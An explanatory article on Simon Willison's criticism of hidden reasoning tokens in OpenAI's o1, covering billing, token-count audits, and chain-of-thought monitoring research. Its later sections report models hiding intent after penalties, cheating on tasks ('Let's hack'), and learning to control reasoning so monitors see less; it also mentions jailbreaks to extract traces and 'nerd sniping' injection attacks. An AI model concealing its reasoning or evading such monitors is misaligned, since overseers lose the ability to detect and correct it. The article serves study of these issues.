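# Simon Willison's criticism of hidden reasoning tokens in OpenAI's o1

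## The o1 launch and Willison's objection

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released two language models, o1-preview and o1-mini, that write out their reasoning before answering a question. OpenAI hid this reasoning from its customers, but developers who used the models in their programs still paid for it at the rate for ordinary output. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected the same day in two short passages of a long set of notes. His complaint is narrower than much of the criticism others have based on the same facts.

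According to PyCon's *Simon Willison*, a conference biography, Willison co-created Django, a Python framework for building websites, and has blogged about programming since 2002. He also wrote LLM, a tool that lets programmers send prompts to language models by typing a command or from inside a Python program. LLM can only pass on what a model's owner sends back, so its users can't see anything OpenAI leaves out of a response.

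### Tokens and chains of thought

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each often a word or part of one. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token of English text is about four characters, and 100 tokens make about 75 words. Developers pay by the token, usually at a higher price for what the model writes than for what they send in. Their programs send prompts to OpenAI's servers through an API (application programming interface) and get back the model's output and a count of the tokens used. ChatGPT subscribers instead pay a monthly fee and type into a web page or an app.

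The practice of writing out working before an answer, as o1 does, goes back about two years. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the final output. When the researchers put a few worked examples before each question, large models wrote out their own working. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest models they tried.

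A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues got much of the same effect without any examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let the model continue, and then fed the resulting text back with a second prompt that asked for just the answer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7% with one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The method did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

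Wei and colleagues ran two tests that bear on whether the written steps contribute to a model's answer. In one, the model printed a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and in the other it gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Both variants scored about the same as no reasoning at all, which suggests that the written steps helped produce the answer. The team also read the reasoning behind 50 wrong answers from one Google model. In 46% of the cases, the reasoning was almost right but contained a small error, such as a slip in arithmetic or a missing step. In the rest, the model had badly misread the problem or its reasoning was incoherent. A developer would want to know which kind of failure had occurred, since a calculator might fix the first but would not help with the second.

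Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour and a chance to debug it, though they conceded that nobody could yet fully characterize the computation behind an answer. In 2022 the steps were part of the normal output, so whoever had paid for them could read them.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI trained o1 to work through problems step by step, rather than relying on prompts to ask for it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, to improve the chain of thought. By OpenAI's account, the model learned to break hard steps into easier ones, catch its own mistakes and drop an approach that was failing. Its results also improved the longer it spent on a problem. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1-preview solved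 44.6% of the problems at the first attempt, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time.

In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), Willison presented the models as a specialized extension of the "think step by step" trick, which he traced to Kojima and colleagues. He disliked the word "reasoning" because he thought it had no robust definition for language models, but he accepted it as a fair description of the problem OpenAI was trying to solve. He then went through the API documentation and listed the terms.

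Only accounts in OpenAI's top usage tier, which required at least $1,000 in past API spending, could call the models. VentureBeat's *What OpenAI's new o1-preview and o1-mini models mean for developers* also reports a 30-day wait after payment and a limit of 20 requests a minute. Developers could not send a system prompt, the standing instruction that tells a model how to behave throughout a conversation, or stream the output as the model wrote it. They also could not use tools, images or discounted batch jobs. A request could take anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes.

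OpenAI let o1-preview produce up to 32,768 tokens in a response and o1-mini up to 65,536, compared with 16,384 for GPT-4o. The extra room was largely for what OpenAI called reasoning tokens, which make up the chain of thought. The API response left them out, but they were billed as output and counted toward the limit. OpenAI advised developers to allow around 25,000 tokens for reasoning on prompts that suited the new models. That is about three quarters of o1-preview's limit and, by the rule of thumb above, room for nearly 19,000 words that the developer would never read. At this point in his notes, Willison found the reasoning tokens the most interesting thing in the documentation and wrote that they are "where the new magic happens".

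People who used o1 in ChatGPT saw a model-written summary of its reasoning, though not the raw trace, meaning the chain of thought exactly as the model wrote it. Willison pointed to a crossword that Ethan Mollick, a business professor with early access, had given to o1. The visible steps included a note that the first letters of 1 Across and 1 Down did not match, followed by a proposal to try a different word. API customers received only the answer and the number of reasoning tokens used (OpenAI added summaries to the API later). A developer on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *How to print o1 reasoning token*, asked why the API could not print what ChatGPT displayed. The arrangement seemed odd because a developer who had spent $1,000 or more saw none of the reasoning, while a ChatGPT subscriber, initially limited to 30 o1-preview messages a week (OpenAI, 2024), could follow it in outline.

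### The objection

At the start of a section headed "Hidden reasoning tokens", Willison calls it "a frustrating detail" that the tokens stay invisible in the API, where developers pay for them but "don't get to see what they were". He then quotes OpenAI's explanation, which he summarizes as safety and the wish to keep competitors from training on the text. "I'm not at all happy about this policy decision," he writes. He develops software on top of language models and says that "interpretability and transparency are everything to me". To him, running a complex prompt and having "key details of how that prompt was evaluated" hidden "feels like a big step backwards".

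Willison mentions the bill first, but his argument depends little on it. He gives it half a sentence and does not return to it in his verdict, where he objects that he cannot see what happened to his prompt. He would presumably have objected to that in a free product too. The bill makes the omission more galling, because OpenAI has counted the tokens and so plainly has them.

That is also why "policy decision" is the right phrase. System prompts and streaming were missing because o1 was an early version, and OpenAI said it was working on more features. But the chain of thought already existed as text, and OpenAI was feeding it to a summarizer for ChatGPT. Sending it to developers would have taken some engineering, but they didn't get it because OpenAI had considered sharing it and decided not to.

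Among AI researchers, "interpretability" usually refers to the study of what goes on inside a network, in its numbers and connections. Willison seems to use the word in a more everyday sense, closer to a programmer's wish to see how a piece of code ran. His complaint assumes, without argument, that the raw trace contains those key details. Wei and colleagues had been cautious about this in 2022, and OpenAI hedged as well, writing of what the hidden text would reveal "assuming it is faithful and legible". If the trace is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, developers lost less than Willison supposed.

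Willison does not specify what o1 was a step backwards from, but he probably meant the practice he had described a few paragraphs earlier. For two years, people had asked models to think step by step and read what came back. If that is what he meant, he had the facts right, because a developer who gave GPT-4o the same instruction received the steps along with the answer. Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024), citing Wired, also described the hidden reasoning as a change from OpenAI's earlier models.

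### Arguments that other people made

Willison did not accuse OpenAI of overcharging or miscounting tokens. He also did not explain how he would use a raw trace to debug a program, or suggest that hiding the trace made AI more dangerous. Other people made versions of these arguments within days.

Several complaints came from developers replying to Nikunj's *New reasoning models*, the announcement that an OpenAI product manager posted on the company's forum. One complained that customers could see only the input and the final output, and had to trust that the output tokens "are generated fairly". The same developer expected trouble whenever something went wrong in a product built on o1, and compared the hidden text to debug logs, which most users never open but somebody has to be able to read. The developer wanted at least a switch to make the reasoning visible, given that "we are paying for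 the tokens". A reader who replied to Willison's launch-day posts on social media pointed out that OpenAI was advising developers to give o1 only the most relevant background documents, yet hid the text that might have shown which documents the model had treated as relevant.

One forum reply disagreed, and it deserves some weight because its writer had read this kind of text. The developer had built a reasoning system that could generate hundreds of thousands of intermediate tokens and, much like OpenAI, hid them from users. The developer found that the tokens gave "hints at most" about how to improve a prompt and were otherwise meaningful only to the model. This is one person's experience with a different system, but it directly challenges the idea that developers need the raw trace.

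A week after the launch, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy made the safety argument in *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness* (2024). The group accepted that hiding the chain of thought was defensible as a default, since some users might find the uncensored text disturbing. It objected that users could not see the text even if they asked, which left only OpenAI's safety staff and a few outside evaluators to check it.

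Willison did not call for a boycott either. He wrote that he expected to keep using mostly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, but his stated reason was that it would take people a while to learn where the new models were worth using. At 11:20 that evening, Willison (2024) announced version 0.16 of LLM, which added support for both o1 models.

On 25 September, Willison used o1-preview to debug one of his Django projects, as he recounts in *Solving a bug with o1-preview, files-to-prompt and LLM* (2024). A test was failing, and he had spent ten minutes trying to work out why. He sent the project's code to the model through his own tool, and after a few seconds it identified the cause, which was that one of his classes called the same function in two places. It also supplied a partly invented quotation from the Django documentation, which he found funny. The exchange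 used 2,538 input tokens and 4,354 output tokens and cost just under 30 cents. Willison did not say how much of the output was hidden reasoning, and he did not complain about it in the post. Seeing the reasoning would probably have added little in this case, because once he knew where to look he could check the diagnosis against his own code. A summary of a long contract would be harder to check this way.

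### OpenAI's warnings to users

According to 80 Level's *OpenAI threatens people who try to probe new ChatGPT models*, enthusiasts began almost at once to try to extract the hidden raw trace with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its rules) and similar tricks. In the week after the launch, users reported that OpenAI was sending them warnings. *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, Landymore's article for Futurism, draws on reporting by Ars Technica and quotes the emails. In them, OpenAI told users that it had flagged their ChatGPT requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards", and that they might lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", apparently an internal name for o1, if they committed further violations. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, who had been attempting jailbreaks, received one of these emails.

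Some users received warnings even though they weren't trying to expose the model's hidden reasoning. Some thought the phrase "reasoning trace" had triggered the warning, and others blamed the word "reasoning" alone. Business Insider described a screenshot from a prompt engineer at Scale AI who got a warning after telling o1-mini *not* to reveal anything about its reasoning trace. If that screenshot is representative, OpenAI's filter was matching words with little regard for what the user wanted. The evidence is thin, consisting of screenshots and users' guesses about what had triggered the warnings. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

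Ars Technica brought Willison's criticism to a wider audience by quoting it in its story on the warnings. Landymore repeated the quotation, calling Willison an AI researcher and placing his words just after a paragraph on how secrecy hampers red-teamers, who attack AI models to make them safer. Landymore's readers could easily have taken the quotation for a protest against the threatened bans or a point about safety, but Willison wrote it on launch day as a developer complaining about what the API left out.

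## Paying for tokens the customer cannot read

In the two years after his objection, Willison published the token counts and costs of many of his own prompts, which show how the charge works. A provider charges for the tokens the developer sends, the reasoning tokens and the tokens of the visible answer, with the last two billed at the same rate.

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (reasoning tokens + visible tokens) × output price

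OpenAI still bills customers for reasoning tokens they cannot read, according to *Reasoning models*, its developer guide centered on the 2026 model GPT-5.5. The guide's sample of the usage record returned with each response lists 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens. The customer can read the other 162, about 14% of the output tokens billed.

The hidden tokens also count toward the context window, which is the total amount of text a model can handle at once, and toward any cap the developer sets on output. OpenAI warns that a model may reach the cap while it is still reasoning, in which case the developer pays for the input and the reasoning but gets no visible answer. The sample code in the guide includes an error message for this, "Ran out of tokens during reasoning".

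### Willison's own bills

Willison, for example, used o1-preview to solve a Django bug. At $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, the 2,538 input tokens cost 3.8 cents and the 4,354 output tokens cost 26.1 cents, about seven-eighths of the total.

He gave a fuller breakdown in March 2025, when OpenAI put o1-pro on its API at $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens, ten times the price of o1. In *29 posts tagged “o1”*, Willison (2025) recounts giving it his usual test for a new model, drawing a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. He then repeated the request with the API's reasoning effort setting on high, which makes the model use more reasoning tokens.

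| | Default effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 81 tokens, 1.215 cents | 81 tokens, 1.215 cents |
| Reasoning | 704 tokens, 42.24 cents | 960 tokens, 57.6 cents |
| Visible output | 848 tokens, 50.88 cents | 499 tokens, 29.94 cents |
| Total | 94.335 cents | 88.755 cents |

To Willison's surprise, the second drawing cost less than the first. The model used 256 more reasoning tokens, which cost about 15 cents, but it saved more than that by leaving out the explanatory text it had put around the first drawing. He worked this out from the token counts alone, but he could not have worked out what the extra reasoning contributed to the second pelican, which he judged slightly better.

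Changing the effort setting can affect the price much more than this. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Google also charges for hidden reasoning. Google launched Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November 2026, and *Release* (Willison, 2026) lists its prices as $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. Within about two weeks of his 18 November comparison of Gemini 4 models, Willison (2026) tried the pelican again with a setting he had overlooked. *106 posts tagged “llm-reasoning”* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hydrogen used 5,311 output tokens at "high" effort, for 3.99 cents, and 31,477 at "xhigh", for 23.61 cents. The same 40-token prompt was almost six times as expensive at "xhigh", and the wait grew from 19 seconds to more than two and a half minutes. These counts include the code for the drawing, which was much more detailed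 the second time, so reasoning probably doesn't account for all of the increase.

### A price that is hard to predict

People who dislike these bills often conflate the complaint that nobody can predict what a prompt will cost with the complaint that customers cannot check the token count afterwards. Costs would still be unpredictable even if every provider published its models' reasoning in full.

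OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Developers can limit the cost with a token cap, but a low cap makes them more likely to pay for reasoning without getting an answer. Without a cap, the model's own limit applies. For o1-pro this was 100,000 output tokens, so a single request could in principle have cost $60. The reasoning effort setting controls the number of tokens only loosely, because the models also adjust how much they reason to the difficulty of the task.

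Experience with similar prompts helps only somewhat in predicting the number of reasoning tokens, which Sun and colleagues note can vary between runs of an identical prompt. The length of the answer is also a poor guide because it makes up so little of the total. They found about 39 reasoning tokens for every answer token with o1, 46 with o3-mini, and 25 with both o3 and o4-mini. At o1's ratio, more than 97% of the output charge is for hidden text. Willison's pelicans had a far lower ratio because the answer was a page of code.

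Other people can also increase the bill if their text gets into the prompt, for instance through a web page the model reads. In January 2025, Willison wrote about an OpenAI paper that used the name "nerd sniping" for attacks that trick a reasoning model into unproductive reasoning. He was disappointed that the paper gave no concrete examples. A developer whose application was attacked this way would see the number of reasoning tokens jump and would have to guess why, whereas a readable trace might show what the tokens were used for.

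### A count that customers cannot check

OpenAI both reports how many tokens a customer used and bills for them. A customer who doubts the total for a visible answer can check it by counting the tokens with a separate program, but can't do this for hidden reasoning because the text isn't available. A developer on OpenAI's forum raised this concern when o1 launched.

A dishonest provider could inflate the token count in different ways, which require different checks. Suppose a model writes 1,000 reasoning tokens. The provider could misreport the count as 1,500, or it could pad the reasoning with 500 tokens of repeated or irrelevant text and accurately report 1,500. Counting the tokens perfectly would reveal the misreporting but not the padding.

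Sun and colleagues include a subtler kind of padding, in which the provider covertly adds an instruction such as "think as many steps as you can" to the prompt. The model then generates every token on the bill, so publishing the tokens would not prevent the practice. It is hard to separate this abuse from an ordinary product decision. A company that sets its default reasoning effort to "medium" or "high" is also deciding how many tokens its customers buy, and it may honestly believe that longer reasoning gives better answers.

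*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a run of o3 on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. The paper attributes more than 60% of that cost to hidden reasoning, so overstating those tokens by 30% would have added over $12,000 to the bill. It doesn't suggest that OpenAI overstated anything.

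### Two ways to audit hidden tokens

Providers are unlikely to publish reasoning that competitors could use for training, so researchers have tried to check the reasoning token count while keeping the text secret. Most of this work comes from one group centred on the University of Maryland. In *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the provider commits to a particular set of reasoning tokens, and an outside auditor then inspects a sample.

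The provider first divides the reasoning into blocks of, say, 256 tokens. It uses a model chosen by the auditor to turn each token, and the block around it, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The two embeddings together serve as the token's fingerprint. The provider then runs each fingerprint through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if the fingerprint changes. It hashes these codes together in pairs and repeats this until a single code is left at the top, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The provider gives the top code to the auditor.

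If a customer questions the bill, the auditor asks for the fingerprints of some randomly chosen tokens, along with the neighbouring codes needed to recompute the top of the tree. A match shows that those tokens were in the set the provider committed to. A provider that reports 1,500 tokens therefore needs 1,500 fingerprints, and must make up 500 of them if the model wrote only 1,000.

CoIn uses two small neural networks to catch the padding. One scores whether the sampled tokens belong in their block, and the other scores whether the block is relevant to the answer. The auditor starts with 30% of the blocks and draws more if the scores are poor. If none of the draws passes, the auditor flags the response, and the customer can ask the provider to justify the charge by disclosing the reasoning.

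Sun and colleagues tested CoIn by adding fake tokens to reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model whose full reasoning anyone can read. When fake tokens outnumbered real ones three to one, the better version of CoIn caught 94.7% of cases on average. When fake tokens amounted to only 10%, it caught 40.1%. The researchers argue that a provider has less reason to cheat for so small a gain, which is true of one request but less convincing for a company that handles millions.

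Honest providers would sometimes fail the audit too. In separate tests, the network that compares blocks with answers correctly passed 87.9% of genuine material, and the one that compares tokens with blocks passed 82.9%. These errors occur partly because some real reasoning has no obvious connection with the answer. The full audit should raise fewer false alarms than these rates imply, because the auditor keeps drawing blocks before flagging anything.

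CoIn also does not keep the reasoning completely secret. An audit exposes up to about 40% of the block embeddings and under 4% of the tokens. When the researchers gave a language model this material and similar documents, it rebuilt passages that kept much of the meaning but little of the wording. A provider worried about copying might well refuse to take part, and CoIn does not work without the provider's cooperation.

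Wang and colleagues wanted a method that customers could use without asking the provider for anything each time. Their system, PALACE, estimates the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer alone. In one of their examples, a word problem about a ship's speed, it has to estimate the 2,624 reasoning tokens that o4-mini used before giving a 326-token answer.

PALACE estimates reasoning length with a small language model trained on problems whose reasoning length was known. During training, each guess earned a reward of one minus its relative error, with a minimum of zero, so a guess 20% off earned 0.8. A separate classifier sorts prompts into general questions, mathematics, coding and medicine, and selects a version of the estimator trained for that subject. If the provider's figure is too far from the estimate, PALACE flags it.

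The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell within 33% of the true figure. With one of the small models they tried, PALACE's estimates were correct for 88% of general questions, but for only 64% of mathematics problems, 60% of medical questions and 58% of coding tasks. These estimates are too inaccurate to settle a dispute over a single bill. Errors partly cancel over many requests, though, and the same model's estimate of the total was off by about 5% for general questions, 7% for mathematics, 8% for coding and 17% for medicine. A large customer could perhaps use PALACE to detect heavy, persistent overcharging.

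PALACE also depends on the provider more than its design suggests. Adapting it to a commercial model would require the provider to release sample prompts and answers, along with the reasoning between them, and guarantee that they were genuine. The provider would have to disclose some of the reasoning it hides, and the auditor would have to rely on the audited company's own data to judge what a normal bill looks like.

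In *Token Inflation* (May 2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider could defeat CoIn, PALACE and a third auditing method, even though the third let the customer read all the reasoning. They recommend tying the token count to evidence outside the provider's control. Secure hardware could sign a record of the computation, a cryptographic proof could show that it took place, or a trusted third party could rerun the request. They did not build any of these, and they leave open how much these measures would cost at commercial scale.

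None of these papers presents evidence that OpenAI or any other provider has overcharged a customer. The researchers simulated overcharging, mostly on reasoning from openly available models, to find out what could go undetected. Their results support the forum developer's point that customers have to trust the provider's token count.

### Paying for the result

OpenAI has a good reason to charge customers for reasoning tokens they never see. The model produces these tokens the same way it produces its answer, which takes computing power whether or not anyone reads them. If OpenAI stopped charging for them, it would have to recover the money elsewhere, probably by raising the price of visible tokens. People with easy questions would then help pay for other people's hard ones.

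Customers can also ignore the token count and look at what a finished job costs. Willison was comparing models this way by autumn 2026. In *45 posts tagged “gemini” and “llm-release”*, Willison (2026) wrote about Google's Gemini 4 Argon and argued that token prices "aren't really comparable" any more because what matters is how many tokens a model needs to achieve a goal. Argon launched at a fifth of the price per token of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its benchmark on both, Argon cost $2,407 and Astra $5,324, a little over twice as much. Reasoning accounted for $815 of Argon's bill and visible output for $313.

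Willison's pelican drawings also cost more on the model with cheaper tokens. At "high" effort, he paid 14.55 cents for a drawing by Gemini 4 Neon and 20.31 cents for one by Gemini 4 Carbon. Neon's tokens cost 50% more at the time, but Carbon used more than twice as many. Willison also thought Carbon drew the better pelicans, so Neon was not clearly better value.

Such comparisons give customers some protection against inflated token counts, even if they can't detect the padding itself. A provider that padded its reasoning would look like one with an inefficient model, and customers could switch to another. This works best for jobs that recur often enough to compare and whose results someone can check. It would be much less useful to a developer who has run one expensive prompt, received a doubtful answer and wants to know what the money paid for.

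## OpenAI's reasons for hiding the chain of thought

OpenAI gave its reasons on launch day, in a short passage of the o1 announcement headed "Hiding the Chains of Thought". Most of the passage concerns chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's reasoning, usually with another model, to look for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI gave the example of a model that manipulates its user. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

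1. If a chain of thought is legible and faithful, meaning that it reports what in fact led the model to its answer, OpenAI can read it to catch misbehavior.
2. This only works if the model can express its reasoning freely, so OpenAI must not train the reasoning to comply with its policies or to please users.
3. Reasoning that OpenAI has not trained in this way may contain text that the company would not want to publish.
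4. OpenAI therefore does not show the raw trace to users.

OpenAI also named user experience and competitive advantage as factors, without explaining either. It admitted that the decision "has disadvantages" and said it had tried to partly offset them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer.

User experience does little to explain why OpenAI hid the chain of thought in the API, where a developer's program can discard whatever it doesn't need. Pages of rambling text might well annoy ChatGPT users, although a button could hide them.

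### Willison's paraphrase

Willison quoted most of this passage, but his summary leaves out its main point, monitoring. He gave OpenAI's reasons as safety and competition. As he understood it, the safety reason was that OpenAI wanted the model to reason about its rules without exposing intermediate steps that might break them.

This makes OpenAI's position look weaker than it is. If objectionable text were the only problem, OpenAI could train the model to reason politely and then publish the reasoning. The monitoring argument explains why it wouldn't want to, since a model trained to produce presentable reasoning might leave out what a monitor needs to see. Willison objected to one side of this trade-off without saying why a developer's ability to see how the model handled a prompt should matter more than OpenAI's ability to supervise the model.

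Willison's account of what developers lost is still correct. OpenAI has to read the chain of thought to monitor it, but monitoring does not obviously require hiding it from everyone else. OpenAI needs a further argument for hiding it, and this is the weakest part of its case.

### Whether the reasoning can be monitored

In 2024 OpenAI described monitoring the chain of thought as something it might do in the future. Two years later, its chief scientist called it the company's "primary bet" for testing whether its methods for making models behave well work (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. So OpenAI was right that the chain of thought would be useful, at least for the models of that period.

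*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper with 41 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explains why a model's chain of thought might reflect its reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing information upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an earlier one only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text at some point, so the chain of thought acts as the model's working memory.

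This does not guarantee that people will understand the text, or that it will include the incriminating part of the reasoning. On easier tasks, a model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, and it could stop doing so. Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete records. A monitor can still use one if it contains a phrase like "Let's hack", which models have written before cheating on a task.

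Monitoring would be much less reliable if models could alter their reasoning to get past the monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tested a simple version of this ability in 13 reasoning models. The researchers built more than 13,000 tasks by taking problems from existing benchmarks and adding an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. They scored each model by the share of its reasoning traces that followed the instruction.

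The scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but still didn't comply. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in one small open-weight model during reinforcement learning. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly.

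OpenAI took this as good news, but cautioned that the ability to follow instructions is only a proxy for the ability to hide a bad intention. The caveat matters because a model that can't stick to lowercase letters for 5,000 words might still be able to leave out one damning sentence.

### Keeping training pressure off the reasoning

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), published six months after o1, provides the best support for the company's refusal to clean up the reasoning through training. It found that penalizing bad thoughts can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave. But hiding the reasoning from customers removes only one possible source of pressure to make it look acceptable. Korbak and colleagues point out that training a model's final answers to look good may also affect its reasoning, because many of the same parameters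 produce both.

OpenAI also accidentally broke its own rule. During reinforcement learning for several models, automated graders could read the chain of thought of the model they were scoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account. OpenAI had used the affected grader on 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through this training, and the company concluded that serious damage was unlikely.

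Redwood, an AI safety research organization, mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. But the evidence could still miss a rare effect. If the model had mentioned a harmful goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader had marked it down each time, the model could have learned to stop mentioning the goal without visibly changing the overall score. The reviewer thought an effect of this general kind was plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, and noted that Anthropic had accidentally exposed the reasoning to graders in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

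Readers of the launch announcement also noticed an apparent contradiction. In the safety section, OpenAI wrote that building its policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach a model human values, and reported that o1-preview responded safely to 93.4% of a set of difficult harmful prompts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. A few paragraphs later, it wrote that it could not train "any policy compliance" onto the chain of thought.

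The two statements are probably compatible. OpenAI could teach a model the rules and how to reason about them without penalizing it whenever its reasoning broke one, but the announcement does not say how OpenAI separated the two. Examples of careful reasoning about policy could also teach a model what its reasoning should look like, even if nobody grades that reasoning afterward.

### Showing the reasoning without training on it

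Critics quickly objected that OpenAI could have published the chain of thought without training on it, by letting customers read every token and keeping their reactions out of training. The objection is logically sound, and OpenAI did not answer it in the 2024 passage. The related worry that almost nobody would check the hidden reasoning is weaker now that automated monitors read much of it. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI says it has added misalignment monitoring to all external use of the model that involves tools.

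The reply to the objection is that publishing the reasoning may give a company a motive to train it. If a customer posted a screenshot in which a model considered an insulting response before settling on a polite one, the company would be under pressure to prevent a repeat, and training the model to reason more politely would be an easy way to do that. Korbak and colleagues warn that visible reasoning could create "significant pressure" to make the text "look safe" and to avoid legal and reputational risks. They also see a benefit, since users could notice and report problems, and they decline to recommend either showing or hiding the reasoning.

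Visible reasoning could also affect training in a less obvious way. Korbak and colleagues note that if the people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning, it may influence their ratings, which then feed into training. The same could happen when customers give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. To avoid this, OpenAI would have to discard those ratings or collect them only from people who hadn't seen the reasoning.

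Pachocki now gives this kind of pressure as the main reason for the original decision. He writes that OpenAI deliberately hid o1-preview's reasoning from users to protect it from "supervision pressure" over the long term. This explanation fills the gap in the 2024 argument, but it means that OpenAI hid the text as a precaution against its own future lack of restraint. The precaution may be wise, but it relies on a prediction about corporate behavior, and neither Pachocki nor Korbak and colleagues give an example of a company that published its model's reasoning and then spoiled it.

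Even if the prediction is correct, it justifies withholding only the raw trace. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that a company could use a separate model to summarize or sanitize the reasoning for users, which would avoid putting strong pressure on the original. OpenAI had been doing this in ChatGPT since o1's launch. The safety argument therefore cannot explain why API customers, for whom Willison was speaking, initially got no summary. The reason must have been competition or an unfinished product.

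### Competition and distillation

Distillation means training one model on the output of another to copy its abilities. A chain of thought helps because it gives the second model worked steps to imitate as well as a final answer. Willison guessed that OpenAI was referring to distillation when it mentioned competitive advantage. Pachocki has since confirmed this in a footnote to his essay, where he calls preventing distillation "a secondary reason" for hiding the reasoning and says that monitorability was explicitly the bigger priority throughout.

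Outsiders can't check how OpenAI ranks its reasons, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in listing safety first. Either motive would lead it to hide the chain of thought. But there is some evidence that its concern with monitoring is sincere. OpenAI has tried to avoid grading the reasoning in training and has reported its failures to do so. A company that cared only about preventing copying would have no reason to do either.

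Pachocki does not say whether hiding the traces has prevented much copying. It denies competitors some of the most useful training material, but OpenAI taught o1 to include the useful ideas from its reasoning in its answers, and competitors can still train on those. They can also build their own reasoning models. In his launch-day notes, Willison expected other laboratories, including developers of open-weight models, to start replicating some of OpenAI's results. Anyone can now read the full reasoning of several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, so a company that wants traces to train on doesn't need OpenAI's. Hiding the traces probably protects the particular strengths of OpenAI's latest model better than it protects the general method.

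### The dispute over Astra

All of these arguments assume that the chain of thought contains much of the model's reasoning. In September 2026, that assumption came into question for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking.

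The reported technique is called recurrent depth. Tech Brew explains that a model using it repeatedly loops its internal computation back through itself instead of spelling out every intermediate step. Results from late layers would then be able to reach earlier ones without going through written text, which removes part of the reason for expecting long reasoning to be readable. Korbak and colleagues warned about designs of this sort in 2025. The method appeals to developers because it needs less computing power to process each prompt, as Fortune (2026) reports.

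Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to Gizmodo, Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but did not elaborate or deny that OpenAI had used recurrent depth. He and Greenblatt both co-wrote the 2025 monitorability paper, which asked developers to publish measurements of monitorability and weigh them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the EU's code of practice turns this request into a filing to the bloc's AI Office.

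Whatever the cause, OpenAI agrees that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the model's system card, a document on its testing and risks, OpenAI says that Astra is also better able to control its chain of thought. Forkast gives control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra, for reasoning within one range of lengths. Six months earlier, OpenAI had found it reassuring that no leading model it tested scored above 15.4%.

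OpenAI attributed the decline to Astra being smarter. According to The Deep View, the company said the model can solve problems in fewer steps and doesn't need to write down every thought on simpler tasks. At a press briefing, Pachocki called the decline "largely just a general consequence of increasing intelligence" and said OpenAI was working on making its models' reasoning more verbose. In his essay, he gives two other causes. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they increasingly mix it with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. He does not mention the model's architecture.

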